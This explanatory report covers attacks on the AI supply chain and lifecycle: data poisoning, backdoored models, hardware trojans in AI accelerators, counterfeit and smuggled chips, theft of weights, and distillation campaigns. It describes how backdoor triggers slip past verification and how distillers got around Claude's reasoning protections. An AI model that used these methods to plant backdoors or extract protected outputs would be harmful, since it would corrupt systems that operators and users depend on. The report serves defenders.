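# Supply-chain and lifecycle attacks on AI hardware and software, and how they differ from traditional security threats

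## What is an AI system made of, and where can it be attacked?

The AI supply chain is everything the builder or operator of an AI system obtains from others to make it work. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance that the security agencies of eight nations issued in March 2026, divides it into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. A hospital that installs a program to read X-rays may have bought it from a small firm. That firm may have adapted a model that a university trained on images from a dozen other hospitals, using free software written by thousands of strangers and chips made in Taiwan. The hospital deals with the small firm and has probably never heard of the other suppliers.

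A supply-chain attack reaches its target through something the target trusts. An attacker can tamper with a component on its way to a hospital, which then installs it, so the attacker never has to break in. In a well-known case from 2020 that didn't involve AI, intruders broke into SolarWinds, a company whose software many governments and corporations use, and put malicious code into an update, which spread their access to thousands of networks. The case appears in *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a white paper by the company Plexal and GCSCC, a cyber-security centre at Oxford University. In the same paper, 78% of workshop participants said their organisation had only limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. That figure is consistent with 14 of the 18 people who answered the survey beforehand, so it is only weak evidence.

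### One model from start to finish

The core of a modern AI system is a neural network, a very long calculation. It turns an input such as a sentence into numbers, combines them with billions of stored numbers called weights, and turns the result into an output. A training program sets the weights. It gives the network an example, measures how far off the prediction was, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the prediction is usually the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025) stresses that what the model has learned is spread across all the weights. An inspector can read an ordinary program line by line, but cannot tell what a model will do by reading its weights.

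Apertus 1.5 is a convenient model to follow because its makers publish the data, code and training recipe along with the weights, which few developers do. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the supercomputing centre CSCS built it in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe its development in *Apertus 1.5*.

Training starts with data, and most of it came from outside sources. One collection of web text made up 47.5% of the text in the first two stages of training. Hugging Face, the company that runs the best-known site for sharing models and datasets, published it. Some image datasets contain only web addresses, so the team had to download the pictures from a great many sites, some of them on security blocklists. Whoever controls each site on the day of the download decides what the team receives. To screen the content of images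 and recordings, the team relied on whatever filtering the publishers had already done.

The team started training from checkpoints of the previous version, Apertus 1.0. A checkpoint is a file of a model's weights saved during training, and developers keep many of them to recover from crashes and to build on later. The smaller model then trained on roughly 4 trillion more tokens and the larger on about 2 trillion. To turn pictures and sound into tokens, the team borrowed the image tokenizer of a model named Emu3.5 and an audio tool named WavTokenizer. The team trained the models with a modified copy of Megatron-LM, which the chip company Nvidia publishes. Training ran on Alps, a supercomputer that the project shares with unrelated scientific work.

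The team then fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, to turn a network that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. The text portion of this data held 3.7 million samples, and other developers' models had written part of it. For worked solutions in mathematics and instruction following, the team used Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and MiniMax-M2.7, which come from four companies. Some answers in one borrowed dataset still contained the name of EuroLLM, an earlier model, and the team had a pool of other models rewrite them.

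Packaging bundles the weights with the tokenizer and the settings needed to run them, and puts the bundle where others can download it. Apertus is hosted on Hugging Face, where users must accept an acceptable-use policy to get access. Handling a model this way can damage it accidentally. When the Apertus team converted checkpoints to another format for testing, the conversion silently dropped a setting, and the converted copies performed worse than the originals. Someone could also tamper with the model deliberately. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that different teams typically handle different stages of a model's life, and that the model is kept in storage between stages, where an insider could exploit loose permissions to alter the weights and thereby affect every application built on them.

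Serving means running the model for its users. The operator often rents the machines and gets the serving software from another supplier. Many operators also quantise the model, which means storing each weight with fewer digits so the model fits on cheaper hardware. They then connect it to documents, filters and tools. An organisation that pays for access to somebody else's model over the internet gets all of this as one bundle and can see little or none of it.

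Updates have their own stage in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026), which divides the life cycle into 32 stages, down to retirement. They are separate because they involve a different kind of trust. An update arrives through a channel the operator has already accepted, often without anyone reviewing it. The paper also links the end of the cycle back to the start. Developers collect users' feedback and train the next version on it, so hostile feedback can become training data.

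### Faults that surface later

Flaws in training data can get past quality checks and affect a model's behavior, which matters a great deal for security. The Apertus team ran into a harmless example. One of its image datasets had machine-written captions, and some still contained scraps of the instructions used to generate them. The overall quality checks missed these scraps. Xu and colleagues found that after pretraining, the model occasionally repeated the instructions or applied the dataset's stock wording to pictures it did not fit.

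If someone had planted the scraps on purpose, it would have been a lifecycle attack, which means acting at one stage of a system's life to cause harm at a later one. The term overlaps with "supply-chain attack" but does not mean the same thing. A free software package that steals passwords as soon as a developer installs it is a supply-chain attack but not a lifecycle attack, because the harm is immediate. An employee who corrupts the company's own fine-tuning data commits a lifecycle attack without involving a supplier. An attack that poisons a dataset that a developer downloads from an outside source and trains on is both. Some attacks, such as eavesdropping on a model while it answers, are neither.

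The stage at which an attack happens determines who can still detect it. A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen input is present, can enter through the training data, through a ready-made model that someone else has poisoned, or during fine-tuning. Plexal and GCSCC point out that a model backdoored during fine-tuning may already have passed its safety and security checks.

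### Hashes and signatures

Hashes are an old tool that helps protect files in transit. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one weight among 8 billion produces a completely different hash, and nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same hash for the formulas still considered secure. Anyone who downloads a model can recompute its hash and compare it with the one the publisher announced.

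Checking a file against its announced hash catches damage and tampering on the way, but an attacker who controls the publisher's web page can replace both the file and the hash. To guard against this, the publisher can add a digital signature, a mark computed from the file with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key made the mark and that the file has not changed since. If the secret key leaks, whoever obtains it can sign any file. The Coalition for Secure AI wants developers to sign checkpoints too, and to verify the signature before starting each new stage of training from one.

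Neither tool can detect tampering that happened before publication, as NCSC-NZ warns in the case of datasets. If an attacker put a backdoor into a model during training, the finished checkpoint will still match its published hash and can carry a valid signature. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes this problem as part of one of four gaps that the usual safeguards leave in AI.

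### How much software is involved

In April 2026, the same two researchers, at KTH in Stockholm, tried to measure how much code an AI system relies on. They listed the jobs software does in such a system, such as organising training runs or storing documents for a model to search, and used a language model to help find candidate open-source projects for each. They kept 48 projects whose use in production was documented by a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog, and made sure that every job had at least one.

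The 48 projects declare 4,664 packages as direct dependencies. Those packages depend on others, and the full chain contains 11,508 packages. The projects themselves contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages add another 309 million, for a total of about 392 million. An operator therefore takes on nearly four lines of dependency code for every line in the projects they chose. More than half of the projects' own code, 51 million lines, is shared infrastructure such as containers and monitoring, which every stage uses but which is not specific to AI.

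The figure of 392 million lines is best read as an order of magnitude for the code an operator trusts without having read it, and an error of a factor of two would hardly matter for that purpose. As a count, it is too low in several ways. For parts written in C and C++, Cesarano and Monperrus recorded direct dependencies but did not follow the chain further. They also left out test code, code copied in from elsewhere, and anything a system loads only while running, such as the drivers for its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic. Datasets and weights are not counted either. However, the stack is a composite, and a given company may well run only part of it. The figure also doesn't measure how many weaknesses the code contains.

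### Who attacks, and what for

Security specialists group what an attacker can damage into three categories. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read something, and it fails when an intruder copies the weights of a company's model. Integrity means that data and behaviour stay correct, and it fails when someone has trained a fraud detector to let through any payment whose reference contains a certain word. Availability means that the service works when people need it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, count the "denial-of-wallet" attack, in which the attacker runs up the owner's computing bill, as a threat to availability. They add five more aims for language models, including fairness and accountability, though these can fail without an attacker.

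AI also changes what an intruder might want. Traditional intruders sought access, higher privileges and data to steal. Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that attackers can now target a model's outputs instead, by slowing the model down, making it less accurate or overwhelming its users with false alarms. An intrusion detector that flags everything, for example, still runs but doesn't help its users find real attacks.

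Criminals want money, so they usually go after passwords, cloud accounts or something they can hold to ransom. States want secrets and lasting, covert access to other countries' systems, perhaps with the option of making those systems fail at a chosen moment. They have the patience for attacks that take years to succeed. A competitor wants the abilities of a rival's model without the cost of training it. Insiders may act out of greed or a grudge, or because a criminal, state or competitor has recruited them.

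An attacker's position probably matters more than their motive because it determines what they can reach. Batzolis and colleagues therefore classify attackers by access. Outsiders have no legitimate access and use channels such as public web pages. Insiders can reach the data and models during development. Intermediaries, such as a model-sharing site or the volunteer who maintains a popular library, handle components in transit. End users abuse ordinary accounts. A competitor can be a paying customer, and a state can belong to almost any of these groups. The groups can be divided further. For example, the people who supply example answers for fine-tuning are often not the people who rank a model's answers by quality, so a bribed ranker could corrupt a model even if all its examples are clean.

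Sorted by where the attacker acts, the main attacks on AI systems look like this:

| Attack | Stage at which the attacker acts | Component | Mainly threatens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit chips and hardware trojans (malicious changes to a circuit) | Chip design, manufacture or resale, before the model exists | Hardware | Integrity, availability |
| Theft of stored weights | Training to serving | Models, infrastructure | Confidentiality |
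| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | Serving | Models, third-party services | Confidentiality |
| Side-channel eavesdropping (reading leaks such as timing or message size) | Serving | Hardware, infrastructure | Confidentiality |
| Altering weights in a chip's memory | Serving | Hardware | Integrity |
| Data poisoning | Data collection, fine-tuning | Data | Integrity |
| Backdoor in a shared model | Training or fine-tuning, before release | Models | Integrity |
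| Malicious code in a model file | Packaging | Models | Confidentiality, integrity |
| Compromised software package or update | Any stage | Software | All three |

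## What harm can counterfeit or tampered chips do to AI systems?

Every calculation a model makes runs on a chip, so a bad chip can spoil a model's answers even when the weights are intact. Sellers pass off counterfeit chips as better than they are, usually for profit, and buyers end up with hardware that is slow, worn out or dead. A tampered chip has a circuit that someone changed on purpose. It may work perfectly for years and then fail when the attacker wants it to. Counterfeit graphics cards turn up regularly, but researchers built or simulated the only tampered AI chips on public record.

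### From design to resale

At a workshop held by NIST, the US standards institute, Intel engineer Matthew Areno pointed out that the chip industry has no standard way of dividing up a chip's life. He proposed seven stages: concept, development, integration, manufacturing, testing, provisioning (loading a finished chip with its settings and secret keys) and deployment. *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025) includes his list.

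Designers describe a chip's circuit in text that looks like a computer program. They buy many of the circuit's blocks ready-made from other firms, and software tools turn the text into a layout of transistors and wires. At this stage, a dishonest employee, a block supplier or a corrupted tool can add unwanted circuitry. The layout then goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Because the foundry has the complete layout, it could alter the design, copy it or secretly make more chips than the customer ordered.

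A packaging plant cuts the silicon wafer into single chips, or dies, mounts each on a base with electrical connections, and marks the part number on the outside. Faulty dies should be scrapped, but someone can sell them. The marking is only ink or a shallow engraving, so a counterfeiter can polish it off and replace it. A server maker then solders the packaged chip to a board among hundreds of cheaper parts, such as the regulators that power it, any of which could also be fake. The finished server may pass through distributors, brokers and second-hand dealers, each of whom can swap a part or lie about its history.

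Mistakes and sabotage in hardware tend to be permanent because nobody can redraw a circuit once the foundry has made it, while a software company can release a corrected version overnight. Rekhi and colleagues note that this difference in the cost of repairs causes tension between hardware and software security.

### Counterfeits

A relabelled chip is a genuine chip with a false marking, typically an older or slower model sold as a newer one. A recycled chip comes off a discarded board and is sold as new, although heat and years of use have worn it. A clone is another manufacturer's copy of the design. Overproduced chips are extra units that a foundry sells without the designer's knowledge. They are physically the same as authorised chips but may not have gone through the same tests. Cloning or overproducing a current AI processor would require one of the very few factories that can make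 such chips, which is probably why the known cases involve relabelling and recycling.

The best-documented fakes are gaming cards. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reported on a customer who sent four RTX 4090s, Nvidia's previous top model for gamers, to a repair technician and learned that only one was real. In the other three, counterfeiters had disguised chips from the older 30 series, whose dies and memory layout are similar enough to pass. Tom's Hardware also reported that in June 2026 a Chinese shop owner examined a broken "4090" that had cost about $222 and found a piece of plastic in place of the processor.

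According to Tom's Hardware's *Police bust chip counterfeiting outfit in China*, a ring in Shenzhen allegedly took discarded chips, polished off the markings with a laser, relabelled them as high-grade parts from Infineon, Texas Instruments and other Western firms, and sold them to businesses through shell companies. Chips of these types control power on graphics cards and motherboards. A bad one can pass inspection and then cause random restarts under heavy load. In AI training, where many processors exchange results at every step, one machine that keeps restarting can hold up all the others. But the intended buyers included the car industry and makers of industrial controls, so any effect on AI servers is a guess. The same article mentions an earlier seizure of more than 40,000 fake Nvidia GPUs but gives no source for the number.

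There is very little public evidence of counterfeit data-centre AI chips. In a thread titled *GPU authenticity* on Nvidia's developer forum, the owner of two H100s, data-centre processors that Nvidia released in 2022, asked whether they were counterfeit or refurbished. Each card had a warranty sticker over a screw, which the owner did not expect on a factory-sealed product, but the cards otherwise looked fine. The case that counterfeiters threaten AI data centres rests mostly on analogy with the consumer market.

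### Hardware trojans

A hardware trojan consists of a trigger, the rare condition that switches it on, and a payload, the circuitry that does the damage. According to *CITADEL* (2026), a paper on using language models to produce sample trojans for testing detectors, the payload can alter results, leak information or reduce reliability.

Testers feed a chip chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the specification, but they cannot try every input. If a trigger requires 64 particular wires to carry one exact pattern of ones and zeros, a random pattern has a 1 in 2<sup>64</sup> chance of setting it off, and a tester who tried a billion patterns a second would need more than 580 years to try them all. A trigger can also depend on history, such as a count of past operations, in which case no single input reveals it. Measuring the chip's size or power use may not help either, because a few extra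 gates can make less difference than normal manufacturing variation. Taking the chip apart and examining it under a microscope is more thorough, but it destroys the chip and requires a trustworthy layout for comparison.

In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) put a trojan into an AI accelerator, a chip specialised for running neural networks, and tested it on real hardware. They used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit its owner can reconfigure. They built the accelerator with FINN, an open-source tool that turns a trained network into an FPGA circuit. They assumed an attacker who has altered FINN but has no access to the customer's model or training data. The altered tool added logic to the network's last layer, where the circuit scores each possible answer before picking the one with the highest score.

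The trigger was a counter. In one setting the payload acted on every fifth image, and in the other it switched on at the fifth image and stayed on. The payload either added 255 to the score of one category, swapped the scores of two categories, or subtracted 255 from one score. The team tested every combination on two small networks, one that reads handwritten digits and one that sorts small photographs into ten categories. These were the accuracies, in percent:

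| Payload | Digits, every fifth image | Digits, from the fifth image on | Photographs, every fifth image | Photographs, from the fifth image on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.96 | 92.96 | 84.19 | 84.19 |
| Raise one score | 76.20 | 10.12 | 69.80 | 10.00 |
| Swap two scores | 89.67 | 74.74 | 81.38 | 68.97 |
| Lower one score | 91.43 | 84.33 | 83.29 | 78.84 |

Raising one score makes the circuit give the same answer for every input, which is right about one time in ten. Swapping scores makes it get two of the ten categories wrong, and lowering a score makes it get one wrong. The trojan used at most 6.71% more of the chip's basic logic blocks for the digit network and 2.50% more for the larger photograph network. Speed fell by no more than 3.5%, and power use changed by at most 11 milliwatts from around 2 watts.

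FINN's check compares the circuit's output with that of the original network. It missed the trojan because it feeds in a single image and resets the circuit each time, so the counter never reaches five. With these settings, though, the trojan is still detectable, because anyone who ran a few dozen images through the finished board would notice an accuracy of 10%. Ahmed and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose a longer count. A 32-bit counter, for instance, would leave the trojan inactive for about 25 days of continuous running on the photograph network, longer than most buyers are likely to test a board.

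A counter harms the victim's results indiscriminately, but an attacker who controls both the model and the chip can be more selective. Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *HAMLOCK* by splitting a backdoor between the model and the chip. They altered one to three neurons, the small units of calculation that make up a network, so that these neurons would produce unusually high values when a particular square appeared in the corner of a picture. A tiny circuit on the chip checks a few bits of those values and, when they are high enough, raises the score of the attacker's chosen answer.

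Without the trojan circuit, the altered model gave the attacker's answer for at most 0.6% of the pictures with the square, but with the circuit, the one-neuron version gave it every time. Scanning the model file therefore won't reveal a working backdoor, because part of it is in the hardware. Amgain and colleagues used chip-design software to estimate that the circuit adds as little as 0.01% in area and power. They argue that hardware tests would be impractical against such a small circuit, but they did not run any. They limited the attack to custom chips for small devices and excluded commercial GPUs.

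A foundry may be able to sabotage a chip without adding any circuitry. Adding three bits gives the same result in any order, so swapping an adder's input wires doesn't change its output, but it does change which transistors wear out. One common type of transistor wears while its input is 0 and slows down as it wears. Heidary and Joardar (2026), in *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition*, simulated a foundry that rewires selected adders so that the wear falls on the slowest path through the circuit. After some years that path takes longer than one tick of the chip's clock, and some sums come out wrong. After four years the average loss of accuracy was 51% for convolutional networks, which mostly process images, and 14% for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Tests before sale don't detect the attack because the new chip adds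 correctly. An operator who replaces chips every three years might never be affected.

Nobody has publicly confirmed a hardware trojan in a deployed AI chip. Smith and Ingram's survey of threats lists trojans in GPUs as a possible way to corrupt models or extract information. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge a "lack of widespread observation of incidents" involving AI accelerators and point to backdoors that others have documented in military-grade FPGAs and in modules that control how a device starts up. The absence of confirmed cases is hard to interpret. Trojans may go undetected because attackers design them to escape notice and hardly anyone takes AI chips apart to look for them. They may also be rare, because a foundry caught inserting one would lose its customers and most attackers can get what they want more easily through software. Builders of military systems have reason to plan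 for trojans, but an ordinary company whose model starts giving odd answers should check almost every other cause first.

### Smuggled servers and moved stickers

A genuine, untampered chip can also end up with a buyer its maker never approved. The United States requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade this rule by lying about who is buying the chips and where they are. Smuggling is usually a customs matter, but it involves the same failure of provenance, the record of where a component came from and what has happened to it since. In late 2024 Nvidia asked Super Micro and Dell, which build servers around its chips, to spot-check their customers. It was worried, among other things, that buyers in China had apparently forged server serial numbers, according to Wccftech, which relayed a report in The Information.

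In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro: Wally Liaw, a co-founder; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user, and a shipping firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. The conspirators allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas to show the manufacturer's auditors. Before a government inspection, prosecutors say, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and putting them on the replicas.

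Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in autumn 2026 (*Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, The Indian Express). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang is still at large (*Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, EconoTimes). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

Other smugglers relied on false names and paperwork. In Houston, Alan Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 in a case over at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, one of several cases described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Hsu had agreed to buy more than 7,000 of the chips from Lenovo, which told The Wire China that the customer had falsified his identity and documents. In a related case, prosecutors allege that workers in US warehouses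 replaced Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", a company that does not exist. Fortune (2026) reported that a Florida scheme allegedly used a fake estate agency to send 400 older A100 chips to China. Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, was arrested in October 2026 over more than $300 million worth of servers. Prosecutors say he told manufacturers that the machines were for Malaysia and Singapore (Los Angeles Times, *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, 2026).

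Paperwork offers no protection when the person who checks it is part of the scheme. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had reached China. Prosecutors say one of the nine, an Nvidia manager, authorised the release of the chips. Fifty of the servers went through Indonesia and eight through Japan and then Hong Kong, according to 24tv.ua's *Працівник Nvidia та 8 його спільників контрабандою постачали передові ШІ-сервери до Китаю*, a Ukrainian article based on The Guardian's reporting.

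These charges show that a label is weak evidence of a server's contents or history, although none of them involves tampering with the chips themselves. If an inspector can mistake an empty shell for a working server because of a sticker, a buyer can also mistake a server that strangers have had open for a week for one straight from the factory.

### The H20 dispute

Smuggling also led to the best-known accusation that an AI chip contains a backdoor. In May 2025 US lawmakers from both parties proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking on exported advanced chips. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip the company sells in China.

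The regulator gave two grounds, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. It said that American lawmakers had called for tracking features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The first appears to refer to the Chip Security Act, as Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) noted. A bill to require a feature suggests, if anything, that the chips don't have it yet. The regulator did not name the experts, and the technology could be mature without being in the H20. The statement contained no test results or analysis of the circuit.

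Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely (Fortune, 2025). Outsiders can't verify that either, since they don't have the design. But the burden of proof is on the accuser, and the regulator showed no evidence. Tracking a chip also doesn't require modifying it. US authorities have hidden location trackers in shipments of advanced chips that they thought might end up in China, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware.

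### How a chip proves its identity

A chip can offer better proof than a sticker. Attestation is a signed statement about what a device is or what it is running, and it relies on the same hashes and digital signatures that protect model files. Details differ between manufacturers, but the procedure generally goes like this:

1. Before the chip leaves the factory, the maker gives it a secret key of its own, stored where ordinary software cannot read it. The maker also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip of that model.
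2. The buyer's checking program sends the chip a fresh random number.
3. The chip computes hashes of its firmware, the built-in software that runs it. It puts them in a report with the random number and signs the report with its secret key.
4. The program uses the public key to check the signature on the report. It also confirms that the certificate really comes from the maker and that the random number is the one it sent.
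5. The program compares the firmware hashes with the maker's list of approved versions.

An older chip with an H100 label fails at the fourth step, because it has no key that Nvidia has certified for an H100. Replaying a report from a real card doesn't work either, since the old report contains the wrong random number.

The reply to the worried H100 owner in *GPU authenticity* recommended this kind of check. To run it, the owner would have to switch the card to a confidential-computing mode, which protects data while the chip is processing it, and install the card in a machine with an Intel or AMD main processor that has a matching mode. Even then, according to the reply, the owner would get an answer only "to a degree of certainty". The check also fails if an attacker physically extracts a genuine key.

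Recycled and smuggled H100s pass authentication because they are genuine H100s. Whether an overproduced chip passes depends on who installs the keys, since the foundry's extra units won't have any if the designer installs them.

A chip with a hardware trojan can also pass attestation. In Areno's list, provisioning comes after design and manufacturing, so a chip sabotaged at either stage still receives a valid key and certificate. The hashes in its attestation report cover the firmware, not the transistors. If the sabotage is in the design, every chip of that model carries it and passes. For the same reason, attestation could not have settled the H20 dispute. It can prove that Nvidia made a chip, but China's regulator never doubted that.

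## How are models stolen, and what can an eavesdropper learn?

A model can be stolen or leak information even when it runs on genuine, untampered hardware. A thief may copy the weights file, train another model on the model's outputs, or calculate some of the weights from those outputs. An eavesdropper usually wants other information, such as what people ask the model or which documents its developer trained it on.

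### Copying the files

At two bytes per weight, the larger Apertus model takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit connection in under 20 minutes. Quantised to four bits per weight, it shrinks to 35 gigabytes. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model for as long as they like and retrain it to drop its refusals, and the owner can't switch the copy off. The owner can't lock the original file away either, because the machines that serve a model need its weights for every token they produce.

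Because model weights are large files, defenders can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte even at one byte each, while its answers to users are short pieces of text. At a limit of one megabyte per second, copying that terabyte would take more than 11 days. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had begun limiting outbound traffic in this way. RAND, a US research institute, grades defences against weight theft in five levels, the highest meant to stop attacks by the most capable states.

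In the best-known leaks of model weights, people outside the company already had the files, so no break-in was needed. In March 2023 somebody posted a download link for LLaMA, which Meta had been giving to approved researchers. In January 2024 a quantised model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

The most prominent prosecution for AI theft concerns information about the hardware and software that models run on, rather than model weights. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer with access to confidential information about its AI supercomputers. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom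 networking card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. The original indictment alleged that he pasted material into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those, which helped him avoid detection.

During the same period, a young Chinese company, Rongshu, offered to make Ding its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded another company, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that referred to Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also said that while Ding was promoting Zhisuan in China, an intern used his Google badge to make him appear to be in the office.

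In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, though each trade-secret count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over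 US AI trade-secret theft*.

The case is good evidence that an employee can copy valuable files for almost a year at a company with a large security team. It is weaker evidence about the theft of weights. Documents are small, and copying them easily passes for ordinary work, whereas someone moving a terabyte of weights would have to get past controls designed for that one file.

### Copying through questions

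A competitor can also copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model, collects the answers, and trains a "student" model to predict them token by token. The student comes to behave more like the teacher, though their weights differ. Labs routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The Apertus team did something similar when it fine-tuned its model on solutions written by four other companies' models.

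The most useful answers include the teacher's reasoning trace, the working it writes out before it replies. A student that sees the trace can imitate each step of a hard problem instead of having to work out the steps from the result alone. The teacher can also grade the student's answers. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so a strong model that does the scoring can replace a lot of expensive human judgement.

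Whether any of this counts as theft depends on permission. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and its terms forbid using it to train competing models. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing so. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

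That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would be unremarkable for a programmer. The developers bought access from proxy services that resell Claude through thousands of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it found the campaigns by looking across accounts for shared payment methods, synchronised timing and huge numbers of near-identical prompts aimed at one narrow ability. Some of the request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

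The numbers grew over the summer. In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported. Three months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gave these counts for five of them:

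| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The periods differ too much for a ranking, and the two Alibaba figures overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Either most of Alibaba's traffic came after the June letter or Anthropic later traced more of it to the company. At its peak the campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about one per account every 100 seconds around the clock. A single busy customer's program can easily send requests faster than that.

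Some of the alleged methods involved people without their knowledge. Anthropic says that Moonshot silently forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as coming from its own Kimi model, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. DeepSeek allegedly did the same to selected users of coding tools. Anthropic also says that Xiaomi replayed its users' saved sessions through Claude to produce training data, that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and that MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own proxy service, which sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

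For those customers this was an unusual supply-chain failure, because their data went to a supplier they had not chosen, in a different country. The forwarded material included live passwords for a Russian government database. It also included footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, uploaded for analysis by a user who Anthropic believes is linked to the Chinese military. An American company therefore learned things that the users, and presumably their governments, did not want it to know.

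Providers have responded by making the answers less useful to copy. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning, and customers' software receives an encrypted reference to the full version, which it sends back when a conversation continues. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly got around this by saving the references and getting Claude to turn them back into text in a new session. Anthropic's later models prevent new accounts from changing earlier parts of a conversation that contains such reasoning, because such changes are a common way to extract it. Anthropic also blocks requests that look like extraction and can require proof of identity. Zhipu reportedly stopped trying to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, then Anthropic's most capable public model, because the model's safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to an older Claude model and another US company's leading model instead.

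OpenAI also made similar accusations early in the year, as did the White House in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber-security agency CISA named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy, CyberScoop reported. One of the six, StepFun, is not among Anthropic's seven.

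The accused developers have said little, but the Chinese government has disputed the allegations. None of the three developers accused in February had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce argued that the accusations have no factual basis because Chinese models come very close to their American rivals and lead in some abilities. In September, it called distillation a normal technical and commercial matter that Washington was politicising, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

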